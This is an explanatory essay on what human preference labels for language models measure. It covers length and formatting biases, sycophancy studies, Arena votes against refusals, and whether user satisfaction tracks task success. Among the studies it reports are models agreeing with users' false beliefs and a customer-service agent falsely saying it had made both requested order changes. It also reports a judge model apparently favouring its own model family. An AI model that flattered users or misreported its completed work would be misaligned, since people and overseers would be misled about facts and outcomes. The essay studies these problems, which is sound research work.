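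The usual method is logistic regression. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the differences between answers A and B, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights to estimate, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)).

Suppose d₁ is 1 if only A contains a list, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. A weight of 0.4 means that an answer with a list has a 60% chance of being preferred to an otherwise equal answer without one. If a warm tone has a weight of 0.2, a warm answer with a list has a 65% chance of being preferred to a cold one without a list. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, except that each answer's score is now a sum of contributions from its features. The regression can separate the effect of lists from that of length if enough pairs differ in one but not the other.

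### Length and agreement

The first studies tested features that researchers already suspected. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested length by guessing that the longer answer in each pair won. This guess was right for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a dataset of human judgments of long answers to questions, and for 59.6% of pairs from the Stack Exchange websites, where users' upvotes determined the winner. Random guessing would be right for 50%, so these tendencies are slight. The guess was right for 63.1% of pairs in a third dataset, but a program had produced those labels by asking a model for one good answer and one bad one, so that figure is not evidence about people.

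In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 23 features at once. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data, noting, for example, which was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. A regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful replies also won more often.

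Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, so the views that a winning reply agreed with were probably often the rater's own. This is a plausible way for satisfaction to affect a label meant to record helpfulness.

### Finding features without a list

In both studies, the researchers could find only the features they had thought to measure. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model read pairs of answers with their labels and propose principles that would explain the choices. Their program grouped similar principles, kept one from each group, and tested how often each principle picked the recorded winner. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of labels on Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. The word "overly" came from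 the language model, and the labels show only that longer answers tended to win.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that finds the features before using any labels. It first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,536) that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Subtracting answer B's embedding from answer A's gives a numerical description of how they differ, but people can't interpret it.

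A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, makes these differences readable by rebuilding each one from a short list of ingredients. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and there were two ingredients, "formatting" = (1, 0, 1) and "refusal" = (0, 1, 0). The network could rebuild the difference (0.8, −0.5, 0.8) as 0.8 × formatting − 0.5 × refusal, which means that A has more formatting and B is the answer that refuses. The real network learns 32 ingredients for each dataset by minimizing its reconstruction error, and is limited to about four of them per pair. This limit, called sparsity, pushes the network towards ingredients that each capture one recurring kind of difference.

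To name each ingredient, Movva and colleagues showed a language model five pairs in which the ingredient was especially strong and asked what distinguished the two answers. A second model then used the proposed name to mark 300 other pairs, and the researchers checked whether its marks correlated with the ingredient's actual values. About 20 of the 32 names passed a strict significance test. The average correlation across all 32 was only 0.33, so the names are rough, and Movva and colleagues advise reading the underlying examples before drawing conclusions.

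The last step brings in the labels. For each named feature, a regression estimates

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ)),

where *z* is the strength of the feature in A compared with B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Including ℓ means that β measures what the feature adds when length is held constant.

Separating the steps also shows which preferences a dataset could have recorded. If both answers to the traveller's question give the correct 23 kg limit, no label on that pair can record a preference for correct limits. PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but they measure different things. PRISM used 21 models, whose answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, which differed mostly in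 what they recommended.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven widely used datasets. They compared a handful of readable features with a reward model trained on the same labels, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Averaged over the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on Arena (then called LMArena), 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

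These are shares of what a reward model can predict, which is limited. On Arena the reward model scored only 0.716, so much of what decides a vote there is either chance or something neither method detects.

The features would probably miss factual accuracy. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. An answer that allows the traveller 32 kg would have almost the same embedding as one that allows her 23 kg, so if a rater looked up the limit and chose accordingly, the results would barely reflect that check.

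The figure for HH-RLHF may be low for a related reason, since the features describe the answers without the prompt. The GPT-4 labels in the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues took the prompt into account, and they predicted choices about as well as a preference model did. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different parts of the data and different scores, but it suggests that Anthropic's crowdworkers cared about how a reply fitted what they had said, which no list of stylistic features can capture.

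There is some evidence that the features correspond to raters' own reasons. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, 60% matched at least one of the features active in the pair, compared with 33% when features were picked at random from the inactive ones.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

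Raters fairly consistently preferred answers that addressed the question directly and answers that used headings or lists instead of plain paragraphs. The effects of most other features depended on the dataset, and some reversed from one dataset to another.

| Feature of an answer | Where it raised the chance of winning | Where it lowered the chance |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF |
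| An informal tone | Reddit, Arena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Criticism and warnings of harm | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing a harmful request | HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset) | Arena |

Findeis and colleagues found a similar reversal with their older method. A principle that favoured neutrality over information matched 58% of the labels it applied to on PRISM, but only 41% on Arena.

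Raters in these datasets judged different questions under different instructions, so the reversals don't show that they have opposite tastes. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments, and someone browsing a forum for fun may want the joke but would probably be annoyed to get it from a chatbot the night before a flight. Whatever the reason for the reversals, a preference label has no fixed meaning across datasets.

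### Votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues found that refusing had the largest effect on Arena. The win rate was 31 percentage points lower for answers that refused than for answers whose opponent refused, so a refusal would win about 35% of the time against an otherwise evenly matched answer. The strongest examples were correct refusals of toxic requests, paired with answers that complied. By the same measure, answers that avoided sexual content had a 14-point disadvantage, even after the researchers excluded pairs with an explicit refusal.

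To see how these votes affect a reward model, the researchers trained one on Arena's labels and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It chose the right answer to 8.9% of the safety questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again, the safety score rose to 46.2%. The paper's abstract reports this gain as "+37%", meaning percentage points. Scores for other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

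A model that scores 46.2% still gets more than half of these questions wrong. But the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect, which a regression can't do. Their experiment shows that a small, identifiable group of votes caused much of the reward model's poor safety score.

This doesn't show that those voters made mistakes. Someone who asks for an explicit story and gets a refusal has received nothing useful, so a vote for the other answer is accurate. The objection to complying is about harm to other people, or a standard the voter doesn't share. Reversing those 1,000 labels is reasonable for safety training, but the labels then record the researchers' judgment instead of what users prefer. The reversal also changed the ranking of chatbots considerably, moving 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on Arena's rating scale.

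### Adjusting for style

Arena's operators had already tried to remove another influence from their ranking. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression that scores the models: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. They measured each difference in proportion to the total, so for length it is

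(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

The difference in length divided by the combined length is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Each model's adjusted score estimates how it would do against an opponent whose answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduced a later version that also adjusts for emojis and for how positive an answer sounds.

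Despite its name, style control also removes differences in substance that go with length. In an example from Li and colleagues, an answer to a reasoning question is both longer and better when it explains its steps. If one model explains its steps more often, the regression may attribute part of that advantage to length. The adjusted ranking helps identify models that win through padding, but it can underrate models that are thorough.

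Citations give a sharper test, because a researcher can check whether they support the claims they are attached to. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions of models with web search. Answers with more citations won more often. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same weight (0.29 and 0.27), and citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

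If voters had opened the links, supporting citations should have increased an answer's chance of winning much more than irrelevant ones did. The most likely explanation is that most voters noticed the citations without opening them. But Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is purely correlational. An answer with many cited claims also gives more information, and voters may have wanted that information whether or not the links supported it.

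### Does length win because it helps?

A feature's name can suggest the wrong reason for a choice. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability lost by 34 points, probably because they addressed something the user hadn't asked about. Movva and colleagues found this explanation by reading the examples. In one, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to help the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

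A preference for longer answers could also look superficial when the extra text is useful. An answer that gives the traveller the weight limit, the fee and a way to avoid it is longer than one that gives only the limit, and she has good reason to choose it. In Search Arena, the weight on length was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for simple factual questions. This fits the idea that people want more text when there is more to say, although they may also have learned to expect short answers to short questions.

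In some data, it is impossible to tell whether raters prefer longer answers for their length or their quality. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared models trained on curated examples with a baseline. The curated models' answers averaged about 340 words and the baseline's 152, and longer answers were more likely to win. But the scoring rubric gave priority to completeness and good reasoning, and the project's framework for good answers required them to give enough context, distinguish scholarly positions where relevant and avoid oversimplification, all of which takes more words. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares preferences and rubrics as ways of assessing quality, the better output was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Raters picked the better output in 66.9% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they chose it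 for its quality or its length.

Style can also make an answer more useful. One Community Alignment rater chose a plan for a cycling trip because its list format made the route easier to read and understand. A regression that treats lists as purely decorative would count this preference as a bias.

Raters may also use style as a clue to qualities they can't see directly, such as accuracy. This often works with human writing, because a person who cites five sources has usually looked at five sources, and one who sounds certain often has grounds for it. But a language model can easily add citations and a confident tone whether or not the content deserves them. That makes these signs less reliable in its answers, and raters who have no time to check facts depend on them most.

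A positive weight on length, formatting or confidence fits all of these explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher has to deliberately vary the style or independently determine which answer is right.

### Rewritten answers and checked facts

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the answers, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, because the instructions might have changed how many mistakes the models actually made.

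Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them when the answer was assertive. The cautious answers are even stronger evidence of tone's effect. According to the researchers, they contained fewer factual errors than answers written under no special instruction, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Tone had misled the crowdworkers about accuracy, so the real merits of confident answers can't explain the result.

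The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are not a perfect standard, since they knew what they were testing. Their result on overall quality is also weaker than their result on errors. Quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68, but better answers may sound more assertive, and the study does not establish which affects the other.

Another part of the same study suggests how such mistakes arise. Hosking and colleagues showed some crowdworkers an answer that belonged to a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but no less factual, and the instructions asked people to judge facts in absolute terms. They still marked it as containing more factual errors. Once they had decided that an answer was bad, they seem to have found fault with everything about it. Ratings of accuracy and helpfulness may therefore be less independent than they appear, even when a form asks for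 them separately.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. To make the false replies as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a preference model scored highest.

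Crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. They had no internet access, which made the test harder than rating with a search engine. It was easier in another way, because the crowdworkers were not the users who held the false belief. Someone who holds it may find agreement even more attractive. The experiment therefore shows that raters who can't check the facts sometimes prefer a well-written false reply to a truthful one, but it doesn't measure how much people enjoy hearing their own views repeated.

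In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji planted flaws in machine-written answers and had both crowdworkers and experts judge them. According to Findeis and colleagues, Wu and Aji found that the judges gave more weight to correct grammar than to correct facts.

Changing only the length of an answer by rewriting it is harder, because a longer version can add a useful example as well as extra words. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then collected human choices on 100 pairs per feature as a standard for judging reward models. The follow-up to *JudgmentBench* made the weaker outputs longer than the best ones and had 12 of the original raters judge 300 pairs again. *JudgmentBench* concludes that even this doesn't isolate a bias towards length, because the longer versions may contain more useful analysis.

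The alternative is to leave the answers unchanged and score them against a standard that doesn't reward length as such. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did this for answers to clinical cases. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but they tended to score lower on the parts of the rubric that matter for patient safety, in both short and long cases. The longer answers may have won because they were clearer or more complete, but greater safety can't explain the preference.

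## Do the answers people prefer help them more?

A preferred answer may be longer, warmer or more confident and still be more useful. To find out, researchers must record what people thought of the answer and separately check whether the task got done. Few studies do both, and their results seem contradictory. In one, satisfaction was unrelated to success, while in another the two were closely correlated.

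### Satisfying conversations that failed

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) of Amazon studied language models acting as customer-service agents that could look up and change a company's records. The customers were also language models, each told what to request and what mood to be in, such as impatient or anxious. After each conversation, the researchers scored task success, mainly by using a program to check whether the shop's or airline's database had ended up as it should.

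Three people then read 150 of the transcripts, without knowing the outcomes, and rated how satisfied they were from 1 to 7. They gave 40 conversations a combined rating of 5 or more. The agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%) and in 63 of the other 110 (57.3%). The raters' satisfaction therefore did not indicate whether the customer had got what they asked for. The correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, which is small enough to be due to chance.

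In one conversation, a customer asked a shop to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a small purple one. The agent said it had made both changes, and the customer left satisfied. Raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. They couldn't tell from the visible chat that the agent had left one of the orders unchanged.

The raters agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement statistic that reads like kappa) of 0.79. Their ratings were reliable but were not a valid measure of task success, which they hadn't been asked to judge. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. But they also rated how helpful each agent seemed, and 63% of the conversations with high marks for helpfulness had failed too. As in the 2016 search experiment, changing the question made little difference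 when the person answering lacked the same facts either way.

The 57.5% figure doesn't estimate how often real companies fail their satisfied customers, because the customers were simulated and the raters were onlookers with no stake in the outcome. Only 40 conversations were rated satisfying, so the true failure rate for such conversations could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, and the study could have missed a modest link between satisfaction and success. The sample was also unusual, because it seems to come from a test in which the researchers ran a single model in 12 configurations and deliberately impaired four of them, for example by limiting how many steps the agent could take.

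The panel's average satisfaction ratings for these configurations are more closely linked to task completion than its ratings of single conversations are. The crippled agents completed 5% of their tasks and averaged about 3.3 for satisfaction, while the others completed 65% and averaged about 4.2. However, one crippled agent, which ran out of steps before it could finish any task, had the second-highest average of the twelve, at 4.64.

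Bodhwani and colleagues found similar failures in an existing set of mathematics tutoring conversations. In one problem, 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times, which makes 330 passes. The tutor congratulated the user on reaching 165, and the user rated the conversation 10 out of 10. Of 31 conversations that people rated 8 or higher, 12 had ended with a wrong answer. This shows that people were often satisfied with conversations that failed. It doesn't show that satisfaction was uninformative, because the researchers compared the failure rate with a fixed limit of 20% instead of the rate in the lower-rated conversations.

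### A judge with access to the records

The researchers also had language models judge the conversations in two roles. One judge played an ordinary shopper, saw only the visible chat, and rated how the conversation felt. The other played a supervisor deciding whether the agent was fit for release. This judge saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, which record what the agent looked up or changed, and was told to put company policy and solving the problem first.

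In a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% failed. The failure rate was 32.7% among conversations that satisfied the shopper and 20.0% among those the supervisor accepted. Given a random successful conversation and a random failed one, the supervisor would score the successful one higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The shopper would do so 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

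Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's access to evidence matters more than its capability. That is plausible, but the supervisor had different instructions as well as more evidence, so the comparison can't separate the two. The supervisor did much worse on the transcripts that people had rated. Of the 63 it accepted, 30 (48%) had failed, compared with 57% of the whole sample. It gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7 even though it could read the tool calls, which suggests that seeing the evidence doesn't help unless the judge works out what is missing from it.

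### Good rankings from poor ratings

The same supervisor was very good at ranking agents. Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 agents built from six companies' models, and the supervisor's average scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the agents' verified success rates. The shopper also ranked the agents well, even though its scores couldn't distinguish success from failure in a single conversation. Its rank correlation was about 0.84, calculated from the averages listed in the paper.

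*Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) found a similarly close match with real people using voice assistants. In the study, 776 people each talked to one of seven assistants for up to ten minutes and then rated it from 1 to 6. In 284 of these conversations, the person had a task that software could check, such as booking a flight or posting a message. Satisfaction and progress on the task correlated at 0.87.

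That doesn't necessarily contradict the −0.15 in *GAUGE*, because Gan and colleagues calculated 0.87 from seven pairs of averages, one for each assistant, while the −0.15 comes from 150 separate conversations. They don't report how progress and satisfaction correlated across individual conversations. Averaging by assistant can change a correlation considerably. In the same paper, people's ratings of naturalness and overall satisfaction correlated at 0.63 across conversations, but at 0.97 across the seven assistants' averages.

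Seven assistants is also a very small sample, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1. There were clear exceptions too. GPT-4o mini's audio version completed 56% of the task steps and averaged 3.5 for satisfaction on these tasks, while Qwen3-Omni completed 37% and averaged 3.7.

A poor signal can produce a good ranking. For example, suppose users approve of 80% of the conversations in which an agent succeeds and 50% of those in which it fails.

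| Agent | Succeeds | Users approve | Share of approved conversations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 74% | 14% |
| B | 40% | 62% | 48% |
| C | 75% | 72.5% | 17% |

After 150 conversations with each agent, A would have a higher approval rate than B about 99 times in 100. But almost half of the approved conversations with B would be unsuccessful. And C, which is slightly worse than A, would have a higher approval rate than A more than a third of the time.

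Averages also remove differences unrelated to the agents. In *GAUGE*, conversations with anxious customers and with sceptical ones succeeded equally often, but the shopper's satisfaction ratings for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. Such differences obscure the link between satisfaction and success in single conversations, but they matter much less to a ranking if every agent serves the same mix of customers.

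The supervisor was as weak at ranking closely matched agents as the example suggests. It put the worse agent first in 27 of the 87 pairs (31%) whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, but in only 2 of the 211 pairs with larger differences. More than half of the pairs among the better agents differed by less than 10 points. Some of those 27 rankings may have been correct, because the verified success rates were uncertain by 3 or 4 points.

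As with search assessors, more judgments don't remove a bias that the judges share. Averaging the scores of four judges again gave 27 errors in 87 pairs, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. The researchers also found that a judge from Anthropic scored Anthropic's agents 0.75 points higher on the seven-point scale, relative to other agents, than a judge from OpenAI did. They attribute this to the Anthropic judge favouring its own family, but the difference could also arise if the OpenAI judge scored Anthropic's agents too low.

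A company choosing between a good assistant and a bad one can therefore learn a lot from average satisfaction. Preference labels involve a harder comparison, because each one concerns a single pair of answers, often from the same model or similar ones.

### Shoppers who trusted a wrong answer

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose delivery vehicles by finding which SUV in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. About half used an ordinary search engine, and the rest used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

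People liked the tool much better, rating the experience 4.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for the search engine. Their preference was justified for the first four pairs, where people with the tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice instead of 3.4 and chose correctly 95% of the time instead of 92%.

The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the tool tended to get it wrong. It often reported one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task specified seats down. Of the tool's users, 47% chose the right car, compared with 93% of the search engine's users. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again. At the end, the tool's users rated its information as no less reliable than the search engine's users rated theirs.

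The result shows what happens to satisfaction when a tool makes a mistake that its users don't notice. The tool's users were like the searchers who were satisfied although experts judged that they had failed. The 47% figure doesn't measure how often such tools mislead people, because the researchers chose the fifth pair to produce errors. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), the version published two years later, reaches the same conclusions.

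In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool. For some of them, it highlighted figures in red if the underlying model had given those figures a low probability. On the difficult pair, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlights, and 58% when the tool also highlighted high-probability figures in green. The improvement came mostly from people checking the low-probability figures.

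Highlighting more than doubled the number of correct choices, but people didn't like the tool any better. They rated the experience 4.2 without highlighting, 3.9 with red only, and 3.7 with both colours. These differences could be due to chance, but a developer who chose the highest-rated of the three versions would have picked the least accurate one.

### Programmers who could run the code

Programmers have an advantage over the shoppers because they can run code to see whether it works. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Automatic tests checked whether each solution was correct.

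Programmers took 400 seconds on average to complete a task without AI. They took 64 seconds less with CodeLlama-34b and 10 seconds more with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. But they accepted only 5% of the larger model's suggestions as they typed, compared with 9% of the smaller one's. Across autocomplete and chat, they also rated the larger model as less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2. This may be because its suggestions ignored the rest of their code, as many programmers complained, and because its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as those of GPT-3.5.

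Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, but the evidence is limited. The 64-second saving could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and so could the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models (p = 0.19). GPT-3.5 saved the most time, 78 seconds, and programmers accepted its suggestions most often, so preference and performance agree for that model. The study gives good reason to doubt acceptance rates as a measure of usefulness, but it compared too few models to show that the two are unrelated.

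The time savings agreed better with how often programmers kept the suggestions they had accepted. The researchers checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the program after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it, so keeping it for a minute reflects a more considered judgment than accepting it.

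Programmers rated helpfulness at the end, when they knew which of their solutions had passed the tests, and they still gave CodeLlama-34b the lowest marks. But they couldn't know how long the same tasks would have taken them without it. Judging usefulness requires comparing the two times, and a person who does a task only once does it either with the model or without it.

In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran a trial that measured both how AI tools affected developers' speed and how developers thought the tools affected it. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. According to Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, the developers thought that AI had sped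 them up. They had seen their finished code and knew whether it worked, but they misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In an update, METR (2026) estimates that developers from the first trial who joined a later one took 18% less time with AI, and that new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect, but METR thinks the tools of late 2025 probably did speed developers up. The speedup may be much larger than these estimates because many developers no longer wanted to do certain work without AI, so the tasks where it helped most were missing from the trial. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents on different tasks at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

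Developers who believe that AI speeds them up are now probably right, although their belief was not evidence of a real speedup when METR first tested it. METR still considers developers' own estimates quite unreliable. METR (2026) later surveyed people about their speed and the value of their work with AI, and described surveys as flawed but useful alongside other evidence.

Users' ratings can also capture something that a formal test misses. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected star ratings from people who used OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, for their own work. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users rated GPT-5 lower overall and on four of the seven matching kinds of task. The paper gives the correlation between the rating differences and the benchmark differences as −0.18 in one place and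 −0.11 in another, but the differences it lists give a correlation of about +0.3. Seven kinds of task are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero.

Users may have been right even though their ratings disagreed with the benchmarks. The benchmarks mostly test an agent working alone on fully specified tasks, while the users were giving it instructions as they went. Users also pushed code to a shared repository 16% less often with GPT-5, which suggests that they were getting less usable work from it, as their ratings implied. Across individual sessions, though, ratings and pushes correlated at only 0.12, and users rated only about 5% of sessions.

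### When people can see the result

The studies that checked results directly differ in many ways, but most of their findings make sense given what people could see before they gave their opinion.

| Study | What people could see | How their opinion compared with the results |
|---|---|---|
| *GAUGE*, human raters | The chat, but not the records the agent had changed | No link in single conversations |
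| Voice assistants | A live display of progress on the task | Strong link between the averages of seven assistants |
| Shoppers | The tool's answer, but not whether it was right | They preferred the tool, but chose badly when it erred |
| RealHumanEval | Whether their code passed, but not their time without AI | Mixed |
| METR's 2025 trial | Their finished code, but not their time without AI | They thought they were faster and were slower |

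The voice study came closest to showing people what they had achieved. A panel on the screen tracked each step as the assistant completed it, so participants could see if the assistant said it had booked a flight but hadn't. The raters in *GAUGE* could rely only on what the agent told them. Participants in the voice study also had an incentive to care about the outcome, because they earned an extra dollar for success.

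This comparison can't prove that seeing the result caused the voice study's strong correlation, because that correlation is also the only one in the table based on averages. A proper test would use the same conversations and show the outcome to some raters but not others. Experiments with hindsight ratings, which people give after learning the result of acting on an answer, come close to this.

On this explanation, users can detect some kinds of failure more easily than others. The Lisbon traveller can see that the vague answer leaves her question open, but not that the breezy one is out of date. User ratings should therefore discourage vague, slow or incomplete answers more effectively than answers that are wrong but look finished.

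Of the 1,485 failed conversations in the larger set in *GAUGE*, 96.5% ended normally and the rest broke off early. The agent had usually said something reasonable and closed the conversation, so a customer would have had to check the order or booking to discover the failure.

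## Why do preference raters disagree, and do they always have a preference?

Two people who judge the same pair of answers pick different winners about a quarter to a third of the time. Some of this disagreement is noise that will average out over enough labels, and developers often treat all of it that way. But raters can also disagree because they imagined different users, like different things or understood the instructions differently. Some may have had no preference until they had to give one.

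### What the agreement rates count

The raters who compared summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another 72% of the time, nearly the same rate as InstructGPT's contractors. Even the researchers who had written the raters' instructions agreed with one another only 73% of the time. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can correct an oversight or settle what a criterion means, but it can also lead the person in the minority to give in without being persuaded.

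Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only 63% of about 320 pairs. That doesn't prove the crowdworkers were worse judges, because agreement depends heavily on how hard the pairs are to compare. Researchers in the summary study agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs and 65% of the hardest, where both summaries came from the same model. Anthropic's two replies could also come from the same model, so some of its pairs may have been similarly hard.

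Letting raters call a tie also changes the agreement rate. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of conversations in which a language model played a customer booking a hotel or restaurant. They chose the system they thought the customer would find more satisfying, or answered "about the same". The two raters agreed on 47.4% of pairs. Excluding pairs that either rater had called a tie raised agreement to 65.1%.

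The 47.4% agreement is better than chance, because the raters had three options rather than two, and the reported kappa implies that they would have matched on only about 35% of pairs by chance. Excluding ties raised kappa from 0.19 to 0.30, since both raters found the remaining pairs easier to decide. Neither figure is comparable with one from a project that forced everyone to choose.

Filtering distorts the figures most. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report a kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, far above the figures for InstructGPT's contractors. They collected three to five labels for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar labels would give perfect agreement. HelpSteer3's six-point scale makes the effect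 less extreme, but the 0.89 is still calculated from labels selected for agreement.

The earlier *HelpSteer2* reports that kappa for helpfulness scores started at 0.465, rose to 0.706 after improvements that included removing raters who often disagreed with the others, and reached 0.791 after the final processing. Some of the removed raters were probably careless, but others may have been careful people with unusual tastes, and kappa can't be used to tell the two apart.

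In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual HelpSteer2 labels, including those that the published version leaves out. Raters' agreement on which answer was better, and by how much, had a kappa of 0.39. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, kappa was 0.27.

| Labels | Who is compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
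| Reddit summaries (2020) | Raters with one another | 72% | 0.44 |
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Researchers with one another | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Contractors whose labels trained the model | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Contractors whose labels did not | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic's data (2022) | Researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26 |
| Simulated customers (2026) | Two raters, ties allowed | 47.4% | 0.19 |
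| Simulated customers (2026) | Two raters, ties left out | 65.1% | 0.30 |
| MultiPref | Four raters per pair, all labels | | 0.27 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five raters per pair, all labels | | 0.39 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | The three most similar raters per pair | | 0.89 (weighted) |

The first five kappas assume that two raters would match half the time by chance. The last three are weighted kappas, which square the distance between two ratings so that large disagreements count for much more than small ones. This weighting suits a scale, but it can hide whether raters agree on which answer is better. It penalizes two raters who slightly prefer opposite answers no more than two who prefer the same answer but disagree on whether it is slightly or much better.

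### Five reasons for a split

Suppose two raters read the Lisbon traveller's question about her suitcase, and one picks the blunt answer while the other picks the breezy one. Several things could have happened:

- One of them misread an answer or clicked on the wrong side. Asking again would probably fix it.
- One of them looked up the weight limit and the other didn't. Sharing the fact would settle the matter.
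- The traveller forgot to name her airline, so each rater assumed a different one. Only she can say which assumption was right.
- They agree about the facts, but one of them dislikes being told off by a machine. No further information will change that.
- One took "helpful" to mean informative and the other took it to mean comforting. The developer needs to rewrite the form.

The label doesn't show why raters disagreed, so a developer who wants to address the disagreement has to find out the reason.

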